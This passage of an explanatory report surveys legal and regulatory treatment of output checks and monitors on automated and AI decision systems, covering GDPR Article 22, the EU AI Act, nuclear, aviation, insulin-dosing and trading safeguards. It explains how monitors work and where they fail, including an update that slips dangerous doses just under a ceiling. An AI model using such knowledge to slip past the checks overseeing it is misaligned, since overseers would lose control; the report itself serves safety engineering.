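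If that view survives the appeal, a check that stops a person's income can itself be an automated decision. The benefits agency in the earlier example stopped 400 payments a week, 320 of them by mistake. A recipient who can't pay the rent because of a halt has already felt a significant effect, even if the agency considers the halt a precaution before the real decision. The agency would need a legal basis for the halts and a quick way for recipients to reach someone who can release the money. It could avoid most of this problem by flagging doubtful payments but still sending them.

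A flag can also have lasting effects. Mike proposes distinguishing one missed opportunity from a judgment that changes a person's standing. A driver who isn't offered one ride has lost little and can get the next, but a driver whom the software fines or moves down a ranking may get worse treatment from then on. The Amsterdam court made a similar distinction when it allowed Uber's allocation of rides but prohibited automatic fines by its competitor Ola. On this reasoning, a lender that deletes a flag once an officer has cleared it is in a safer position than one that leaves it on file, where it could count against the customer's next application.

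A collective action under Dutch law accuses Uber of using solely automated decisions to set drivers' pay and allocate their work, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). Uber rejects the claims. The case could show whether a court will apply Article 22 to thousands of minor adjustments that together affect someone's income.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let an organisation automate a decision even when a person could have made it. The lender's 800 approvals would then be easier to justify, though they would still be automated.

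### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

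For most decisions, the Act removes the need to rely on a contract, an authorising law or consent. The lender could approve its 800 applications automatically as long as it informed customers, let them respond, offered human intervention and let them contest the result. A stricter rule still covers decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so an insurer that reads medical histories would have less freedom than the lender, even if they used very similar software.

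The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explained meaningful review in AI guidance it wrote under the old law. Reviewers must consider all the input data and any other relevant factors, weigh up the recommendation, and have the authority and competence to reject it. An officer who sees only a red flag and a score wouldn't meet this standard.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks British law protects people too little. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. The committee calls for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its recommendations don't bind the government.

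The committee also objects that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. This matters for output checks because a lender that buys a model and a check from one vendor may be unable to test either properly. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, which would often be the vendor.

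### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR determines when an organisation may automate a decision about a person. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build and use the systems involved, and its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many AI systems in medical devices. The Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so a lender using such a system has to comply with both.

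Under Article 9, the company that develops a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. The company has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. For risks it can't eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. An output check is usually one of these measures, so a developer shouldn't use one as an excuse to leave a fixable flaw in the model.

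The remaining risk must be acceptable, and the developer must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Article 9 also requires the developer to consider how the Act's requirements interact. A careful developer could use this step to look for common-cause failures, but the article doesn't mention them. Nor does the article set a risk reduction factor or limit the credit a developer may claim for a check. A developer could multiply the separate error rates of a model and its check, as in the insulin example, without breaching any explicit rule.

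Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. The last requirement works well for an industrial robot, but it is not obvious what a safe state would be for a lender's system.

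Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to review every output. The lender could comply while leaving its 800 approvals unreviewed, provided trained staff monitored the system and could override or stop it. So monitoring that satisfies the AI Act may still leave the approvals subject to Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, and Mike describes a related worry of Sarra's. A company that adds the human oversight required by the AI Act might claim that its customers have lost their GDPR rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. They would keep only the AI Act's narrower right to an explanation. Sarra answers that only a specific, traceable intervention that determines the outcome should take a decision out of Article 22. That would prevent companies from using general oversight to avoid the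 GDPR.

The Act comes closest to requiring separate safeguards in Article 14, which has a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. These checks are still not fully independent in the engineering sense, because both people may look at the same blurred photograph and make the same mistake.

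Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults, both inside the system and in its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require it. Redundancy also doesn't guarantee independence, since the backup could be a second copy of the same check.

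Therefore, none of the three articles requires an output check to be independent of the model. A developer that wants to claim independence has to take its criteria from elsewhere, such as functional safety standards.

### Is the check itself regulated?

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act without changing the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 15. It changed the definition of a safety component, which now includes any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A learned check that stops overdoses in an automatic insulin pump would meet this definition. If an outside body must also assess the pump before sale, the check can be a high-risk AI system in its own right. Its developer would then have to manage the check's risks and make it robust, as the Act also requires for the model it guards.

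A learned check on loan decisions wouldn't be a safety component, because it protects applicants from unfair treatment rather than from injury or damage. If the developer built it into the credit system, it would still matter to the assessment of that system.

The Act's definition of AI generally leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so a deterministic check such as a ten-unit dose ceiling isn't an AI system on its own. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing Binns and Veale's article for the legal journal Jotwell, warned in 2022 that this approach would leave gaps in protection, because simple rules can also decide what happens to people. Article 22 of the GDPR also covers decisions made by simple rules, as the Finnish age limit showed.

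### Later deadlines and missing standards

Developers have more time to comply than the Act first gave them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by a law firm, gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

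The stand-alone systems would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026. A credit system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless someone substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone modifies them. A substantial modification is broadly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Replacing an output check could count as a substantial modification if the developer had relied on the old check to make the remaining risk acceptable.

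Some of these duties may shrink for medical device makers. The European Union now allows the Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must set out the details by August 2027. Any requirement for independence in such a product could then come from product law.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume that they comply with the Act. The Commission must now also request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. It missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A harmonised standard could still specify how separate a check must be from its model. Without such a standard, developers have to decide what "as resilient as possible" means and later defend their answer to a regulator.

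### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. For federal agencies, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

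Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and give the people affected a way to appeal. They must also ensure suitable human oversight and, when practicable, an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices and must stop using any system that doesn't comply unless an official grants a waiver.

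The memorandum is unusual in requiring a fail-safe, but it doesn't require one that is independent of the model. It also leaves agencies to decide what minimises harm, which is difficult when a halt can hurt people too. The rules don't apply to private lenders.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology cover private businesses, and those already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses must tell people about the technology before using it and explain its role on request. They must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers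 an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

California's rules cover approvals as well as refusals, as Article 22 does, so they would apply to software that approves 800 tenants without review. They might not apply to the lender, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy statute.

Several states restrict automated refusals in health insurance more than automated approvals. Insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. A California law in force since 2025 prohibits AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Texas goes further and bars automated systems from making any part of an adverse determination, though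 insurers' reviewers may use them for administrative support and fraud detection.

Under laws like these, an insurer could let software approve 800 of 1,000 requests for treatment and send the other 200 to a doctor. This is the lender's arrangement, but here it follows the purpose of the law, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money while a wrong denial can harm a patient's health. Most importantly, the output check must then block any denial that a doctor hasn't decided. A deterministic check can do this reliably, since it only has to test whether the output is a denial and whether a doctor has made the decision.

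It is harder to establish whether the doctor adds protection, because reviewers often follow a machine's advice. Arizona has addressed this since July 2026 by requiring an insurer's medical director to personally review any denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. This legal requirement of independence applies to the medical director, not the software.

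## How do nuclear, aviation and medical regulators assess these safeguards?

A company that wants to run a nuclear site, sell an aircraft or market an insulin controller must persuade a regulator that its equipment is safe enough. Regulators judge the whole system, so a good output check can reduce what the company has to prove about the AI model. Nuclear and aviation regulators have so far published mostly research, guidance and proposals on AI, while the FDA already has binding rules for software that doses insulin.

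### Weld inspection and waste sorting in Britain

British nuclear law largely sets goals and leaves the methods to the companies that run the sites. Each company writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is acceptably safe for its stated use. The company must also show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, partly by comparing its design with the alternatives.

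*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), shows how this might apply to AI. From September 2025 to March 2026, ONR, other British regulators and four nuclear companies worked through two possible uses of computer vision. ONR doesn't treat the results as a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real proposal.

One use is inspecting welds, where a missed defect could lead to a radioactive leak. An AI model detects defects in radiographs, and a second model classifies each defect as actionable or not. A radiographer then reviews every image with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared images. The companies aim to detect 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence, the current industry standard.

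The second model adds no protection against missed defects, because it sees only what the first model has found. It can also dismiss real defects. If each model recognises 90% of the actionable defects that reach it, the pair passes on only 81%. To achieve 90% together, each would need to recognise about 95%. A radiographer who rechecks one cleared image in twenty, and never makes a mistake, will find only about 5% of the defects that the models missed. That could reveal that the models are performing badly, but it would protect few individual welds.

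The developers trained and tested these models only on images that contain defects. Such a test can measure the miss rate but not how often the models raise false alarms on sound welds. Defects are also rare because the manufacturing is good, so the companies may need synthetic images or images from other applications. Like planted errors, synthetic defects can be misleading if they are easier to spot than real ones.

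The other use is handling radioactive waste. In one version, a camera system picks out particular items, which operators now do by eye, and a gamma detector without AI then checks the radioactivity of the selected items. The detector uses different evidence from the camera, so an odd shape or poor lighting that confuses the camera shouldn't affect the radiation reading. But the detector can correct only wrong selections. The model currently detects about 80% of the items it should, so it misses about 200 in every 1,000, and even a perfect detector won't find those unless it also scans the rest of the waste. The current manual process has put no waste in the wrong category, and the companies want to match that record while working faster.

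A third system would film drops of sludge, estimate how runny it is and advise staff how far to fill a storage container. Its preliminary target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. If the model were right about 80% of drops, and its errors were independent, about 90% of sets of three would meet that target. But the model could easily misjudge all three drops for the same reason, because they come from the same sludge and are filmed under the same lamp. The modest target is easier to defend because qualified staff make the final decision.

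ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is not approval, because the outcome depends on designs that the companies haven't finished. ONR accepted that later steps in the work partly compensated for the models' failures and so reduced the reliance on AI. A check can therefore lower the demands on a model in a British nuclear safety case, as long as it covers the relevant failures. The gamma detector would lower those demands for wrong selections but not for overlooked items.

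ONR also suggests using early operation to measure false positives and false negatives. An operator would begin with strict controls and relax those that prove unnecessary. For the waste system, that could mean scanning everything at first. When the operator stops scanning everything, it should keep scanning a random sample so that it can still estimate how many items the model overlooks.

ONR doesn't expect a company to repeat every test after each later change, and proposes an impact assessment to decide which tests to repeat. NCC Group are less optimistic about machine learning, because retraining can introduce errors that seem unrelated to what the developers changed. An assessment based only on the list of changes could miss these errors. If a contractor supplies the model, the nuclear company remains legally accountable and has to understand how the model fails.

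### No failure rate for the model

*Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) sets out principles shared by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators. The principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of a system doesn't bind the others.

The three regulators' most important point for output checks is that nobody has a method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component within a system. A developer can count a model's errors in a test, but that rate holds only for inputs like those in the test. Without a dependable figure for the model, a company can't complete the usual calculation of how often an accident will happen. The regulators conclude that a system's integrity may have to come from its architecture instead. Conventional software or hardware could limit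 the AI's outputs, or "another independent system of sufficient reliability" could manage the consequences of its failure, though they don't specify how reliable that system must be.

The regulators explain when a company will need such a safeguard. If an AI tool helps to design a safety system, engineers have time to verify its output before anyone relies on it, and the regulators expect that verification to be robust. If AI controls the plant directly, there may be no time to verify its output, so either the AI has to work or something more robust has to limit the harm if it fails.

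To keep safeguards independent, the regulators recommend diversity, redundancy, separation and segregation, so that safety never depends on a single layer. They prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyse how it fails. They also warn that one AI system installed at several reactors could cause the same failure at all of them. A hospital group that uses the same dose-checking software on every ward faces the same risk.

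An AI system can make a separate safeguard fail more often by increasing how often that safeguard has to act. The regulators give the example of a model that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine may then shut down unexpectedly more often, and the reactor shuts down each time. If the reactor's protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, an increase from one demand a year to five reduces the average time between failures from 10,000 years to 2,000. A safety case for the AI therefore has to cover its effect on how often other safeguards are needed, even if it has no connection to them.

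### Three kinds of monitor

NCC Group describe an architecture for detecting AI failures, with monitors at three points. An environment monitor checks whether conditions and inputs are within the range the AI can handle. A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty or stress. A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against limits, so most output checks are behaviour monitors.

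The monitors have to keep the system inside both a safe region, where the plant is not in danger, and an effective region, where tests have shown that the AI does its job well. The operational envelope, meaning the conditions expected in normal use, should lie inside both.

Suppose an AI model controls the cooling of a storage pond. Engineers have shown that the pond is safe below 60°C and that the model works well between 20 and 40°C. Staff normally keep the water between 25 and 35°C, which is the pond's operational envelope. At 38°C the pond is outside that envelope, but it is still safe and the model still works, so the system may recover without help. At 45°C the pond is still safe, but no one has shown that the model works at that temperature. The environment monitor should disconnect the model at that point or sooner, while there is still time to cool the water, whereas a check based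 only on the safety limit would not act until 60°C.

Unlike the model in this example, a real AI system may work at 30°C and 32°C but fail at 31°C, so nobody can be sure that the effective region contains the whole envelope. Some conditions are also hard for software to recognise. It is easy to specify that a camera system needs good lighting, but it may be hard to decide whether a particular image is bright enough. NCC Group suggest changing the surroundings instead, for example by installing lamps and a sensor that confirms they are bright enough. That sensor would be easier to assess than a learned detector of dark images.

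Health monitors are the weakest candidates for an independent control because, like confidence scores, they usually depend on the AI they check. Behaviour monitors can be entirely conventional but, like any tight cap, they trade some usefulness for safety.

Every monitor also needs a fallback. The pond could go back to an ordinary thermostat, much as a Simplex design returns to its simple controller. NCC Group doubt that a conventional backup will often be available and expect control to pass to a person in most cases. The safety case then has to show that the person notices in time and can do the job.

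Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion study by the same consultants, classifies AI systems partly by whether conventional monitors or human supervisors can detect their failures. If a system has a minor effect on safety functions, the risk of deploying it is low when its failures are detectable and medium when they aren't. If it has a significant effect, the risk is medium when its failures are detectable and high when they aren't. A monitor that detects failures can therefore lower the rating by one step. This doesn't apply to plausible but wrong answers, because a conventional monitor can't distinguish them from right ones.

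Adelard still list how much monitors can reduce risk as a research question. They advise the industry to start with systems that have at most limited control of a plant. They think British nuclear regulation of AI is at an early stage of identifying gaps, and expect the first acceptance of AI for low-integrity uses in the next phase. ONR knows of only limited examples of AI in operation anywhere, especially for safety-related functions.

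Regulators, operators and technology companies reached similar conclusions in an international exercise, where they examined a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in a nuclear plant's sensor data. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says they agreed that an AI system's explanations of its outputs aren't enough when safety is at stake, and that several layers of protection remain essential. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that participants discussed confirming the AI's outputs with fixed rules or physics-based models.

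One aim of the hypothetical system was to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. This would reduce the margin that gives other safeguards time to act, so participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. Their conclusions are not an approval of any product. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project*, the process does not endorse a technology or provide a short cut through regulation.

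### Aircraft

Aviation regulators already have a strict rule about shared failures that applies whether or not a system contains AI. For large aeroplanes, the certification specifications of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require any catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, or roughly once in a billion flight hours. They also require that no single failure can cause one. If a learned landing system and its monitor relied on the same camera, and a camera fault could mislead both and cause a crash, the design would break the single-failure rule however rarely the camera failed.

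EASA's documents on AI are not yet binding. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists guidance published in March 2024, a proposed new version from June 2026, and NPA 2025-07, a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which responds to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal is to carry the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Until EASA adopts these changes, a manufacturer has to satisfy the existing rules and can use the guidance to prepare its evidence.

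EASA wants the applicant to define what the AI is for and the conditions in which it may operate. The evidence should cover the training data, tests in normal and abnormal conditions, the role of the crew, and monitoring after the system enters service. The amount of evidence needed depends on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the AI. Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives for developers but has no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. Two manufacturers could therefore offer quite different evidence for the same objective.

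EASA says most clearly that a check can reduce the requirements on AI when it discusses tools that approved organisations use in their work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the organisation may not have to qualify the tool, meaning formally show that it can be trusted. For example, if an AI tool reads inspection photographs of engine blades and an inspector examines every blade without relying on the tool, a mistake by the tool does little harm. If the inspector examines only the blades the tool flags, the organisation is relying on the tool for all the others and should have to qualify it. The same problem would arise with the British weld system, where only a sample of the cleared images is checked.

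For AI in the aircraft, EASA's 2024 guidance includes a step called safety risk mitigation. The developer first gathers evidence about how the model learned and how well people can understand its outputs. If too much risk remains, the developer adds another safeguard, such as a monitor that checks the outputs and switches to a conventional backup. The monitor can make up for gaps in the evidence, but the developer still has to gather that evidence.

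NPA 2025-07 would also impose restrictions that a manufacturer couldn't avoid by adding a monitor, even an excellent one. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposed framework classifies AI by its level of authority and adjusts the requirements to its effect on safety. It would initially limit how critical an AI system may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to continue learning in service. EASA's proposed new guidance, however, explores more advanced automation, including operations with nobody present.

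In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) plans to introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and to rely on existing aviation requirements as far as possible. The FAA distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn, because tests of a fixed model remain relevant for longer. The roadmap is a plan rather than a rule, and a manufacturer that wants to rely on the ASTM standard for run-time assurance still needs the FAA to accept that method for the aircraft in question.

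EASA's September paper describes AI uses that companies are exploring, such as assistance for pilots and air traffic controllers, but it names no flight function that the agency has certified. The evidence that aviation regulators will accept a monitor as a safeguard for a learned model is therefore weaker than the amount of guidance suggests.

### Insulin software in the United States

The FDA's 2018 rule covers software that only recommends insulin doses, so a separate rule covers controllers that calculate a dose and command a pump to deliver it. The FDA created this device category in December 2019, when it authorised the pump maker Tandem's Control-IQ controller.

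The maker of such a controller must provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use, and a study showing that people can use the device safely. The maker must also trace every hazard to a control, such as an insulin ceiling, and show that each control works in the final design. The ceiling can help the device pass review, but it can't replace the clinical data, because the FDA wants to know how patients fare when the whole system doses them.

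In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, those who used Control-IQ increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The trial tested the algorithm, its limits and the pump together, so it can't show how much protection the limits provided. A regulator would need other tests to give the limits a separate risk reduction factor.

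The rule doesn't require a dose limit to run on separate hardware or use separate data. It generally requires the glucose readings to come from a type of sensor that meets FDA requirements. A better sensor makes it less likely that one wrong reading will affect both the dose calculation and the limit, but it can still happen. The maker must also show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump. The controller must keep a record of its commands, alarms and malfunctions.

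Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts insulin accordingly. Engineers designed its algorithm, whereas Desman and colleagues trained their model on patient records. Control-IQ's authorisation shows that the FDA will accept automated dosing with good clinical evidence, but not that it would accept a learned model on the grounds that a simple ceiling limits its doses.

Software that only advises a clinician may be exempt from these requirements. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, explains this test and recommends that makers describe in plain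 language how the software works, which data it relies on and how well it performed in validation.

A program that applies a hospital's published insulin protocol could pass this part of the test, because a nurse can look up the patient's glucose, find the right row of the protocol and arrive at the same dose. Desman and colleagues' model is harder to review, because a nurse couldn't tell from a list of its inputs why the dose was four units instead of six. Hourly dosing may also leave too little time for a proper review. Adding a ten-unit ceiling wouldn't change the result, because it wouldn't explain a dose of four.

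The FDA uses "independently" differently from engineers. The nurse must be able to form a separate judgment, but may use the same patient record as the software, including any errors in it. The test also concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, but clinicians often accept wrong advice they could have checked. So a hospital that uses unregulated software shouldn't count the nurse as an independent control just because the software passed the FDA's test.

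Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This may not apply to an insulin model, because several doses are often reasonable.

### Machinery in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, treats a learned check more strictly than a conventional one. An outside body must assess a safety component before sale if it uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This could include a learned system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near, but not a fixed light beam that does the same job. Whether it includes models that stop learning before they are sold is open to dispute. The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep self-evolving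 machines within their defined task and space, and a conventional limit can help them do so.

### A safety case for a dose limit

In ONR's workshops, participants built mock safety cases on three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. A hospital that adds a ceiling of ten units an hour to its insulin model can use the same structure, with separate claims for independence and for what happens after a halt.

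| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assessor's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units is a suitable limit | Adults on this ward shouldn't need more in an hour, and more could cause dangerously low glucose | Past doses and outcomes, review by diabetes specialists, a list of excluded patients | Eight units could harm some patients, and a few may need twelve |
| The check halts every model dose above ten units | The pump accepts a model dose only with a pass from the check | Network plans, tests just below and above the limit, tests with blank values and wrong units | A nurse can still type the dose into the pump by hand |
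| A fault in the model can't disable the check | The check has its own computer and reads the insulin's strength from the label on the bag | Tests in which engineers crash the model, overload the network and corrupt the shared drug record | The same team wrote both programs and may have misread the same guideline |
| Patients are safe after a halt | A nurse applies the ordinary protocol within 15 minutes | Timed drills, including at night | A network fault could halt every patient's dose at once |
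| These claims will stay true | Staff reassess them before any change to the model, check, pump or insulin supply | Version records, monthly test doses, expert review of a sample of passed doses | An update could replace huge overdoses with errors just below the limit |

The hospital can meet some of these objections by claiming only that the check stops doses above ten units when the model recommends them, and by finding another safeguard for doses that nurses enter by hand. It could also ask a specialist from outside the team to write the limit from the original guideline, which would make a shared misreading less likely.

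Other objections require changes on the ward. If a network fault halts the doses of 20 patients and each patient takes three minutes, one nurse needs an hour to attend to them all. The hospital would need four nurses to finish within 15 minutes, or a safe way for most of the patients to wait longer. A drill with a single halted dose would not show this staffing problem.

The objection about updates is easy to miss because an update can reduce the number of halts while letting more dangerous doses reach patients. Suppose the model proposes 30 dangerous doses a day, ten of them above the check's ceiling. The check halts those ten, and the other 20 reach patients. An update then lowers each of the ten to nine units, which is below the ceiling but still dangerous. The check now halts nothing, and all 30 reach patients. Staff who watch only the number of halts would think the update had worked,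 so the evidence has to include doses that passed.

Even without the update, 20 dangerous doses a day would reach patients. A British-style assessor would ask whether the ordinary insulin protocol could do better, and what benefit justifies using the model. The FDA would look for the answer in clinical data on the patients who received the doses the ceiling allowed.

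## How do financial supervisors treat automated checks?

In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers that give customers direct access to an American stock exchange to have software that can refuse their orders. Until then, some brokers let fast-trading customers send unchecked orders under the broker's name, so one customer's faulty program could leave the broker with debts it couldn't pay.

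Under the rule, the broker must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker has to stop these orders before they reach the exchange, not just flag them. The rule applies equally whether a person, a fixed program or a learned model produced the order. It contains no figures, so each broker chooses its own limits and has to be able to defend them.

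The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It can buy the software from a vendor, but it can't let the customer run the checks or set the limits. Under a narrow exception, the broker can assign some regulatory checks to another broker that knows the final customer better. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Exclusive control makes the check independent of the customer, who might want looser limits, but not independent in the sense of IEC 61511, the process safety standard. When a broker trades for itself, the same firm runs the trading program and the check, and the rule doesn't require separate servers, data or teams.

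### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The first firm the SEC penalised under this rule was Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. The SEC's order of October 2013 describes the failure. Knight's router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the market. In late July 2012, Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August.

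The new code reused a marker that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted filled shares without retesting Power Peg. When marked orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg sent small orders to the market without stopping. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and short sales of about $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million.

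Most of Knight's checks examined orders before the router received them, and those 212 orders were fine. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with the orders that had come in. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Checking the size and price of each order might not have helped much, because the small orders were presumably ordinary ones. They were dangerous because there were so many of them, just as several insulin doses that are each permitted can add up to a dangerous total.

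The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but no software blocked further orders once the account passed that limit. At that morning's average rate, this would have taken about a second. Staff were supposed to watch positions on a screen that didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

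Technicians first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which allowed incoming orders to activate Power Peg there as well. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, so its engineers were diagnosing the fault while the router kept trading.

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to quote prices in live trading. It fixed that problem, but the SEC criticised it for not asking more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them or why. A control that could do this would be close to the definition of an independent control, and an enforced limit on the account would have come much closer to meeting it than another fix for the last bug. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, far less than its later trading loss. None of the software involved was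 AI.

### Kill switches and hard blocks in Europe

Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must also limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. After a preset number of repeated trades, the software must disable the algorithm until a designated member of staff turns it back on, a control especially relevant to the Knight case.

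A kill switch can't undo completed trades, so Knight's savings from one would have depended on how soon somebody used it. The EU rules therefore also require real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of the event. Both the trader in charge and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must do this monitoring, though they might be looking at the same data.

Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and a case at Citigroup shows how British supervisors regard a check that only warns. In May 2022, a London trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises firms' conduct, found in 2024 that Citigroup had no hard block to reject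 the whole order. A pop-up had listed warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through them all. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

The supervisors penalised the firm for the part of the error that got through, even though its checks had blocked 57% of it. They could be this strict because nobody needs to sell $444 billion of shares in one order, so blocking an order that size would cause almost no false alarms. It's much harder to find a limit for loans that causes so few.

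### The American guidance on bank models

For lending and most other uses of models, American supervisors rely on guidance rather than compulsory checks. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how banks test their models since 2011.

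Whether the guidance covers an output check depends on whether the check is a "model". The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software that has no such theories behind its design or use. In a footnote, they also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". For a bank that checks its loan decisions, this has an odd result:

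| Check on a loan decision | Treatment under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that halts any loan above $50,000 | Outside, because it is simple and deterministic |
| Trained classifier that estimates the chance of fraud | Inside, so the bank would normally validate it |
| Language model that judges whether a refusal letter is misleading | Outside, because it is generative AI |

Leaving out the fixed rule makes sense because anyone can read and test it. The language model is left out because the agencies haven't settled how banks should test such systems. A bank that replaced its fraud classifier with a language model would move from the middle row to the bottom one, even though the new check would probably be harder to validate.

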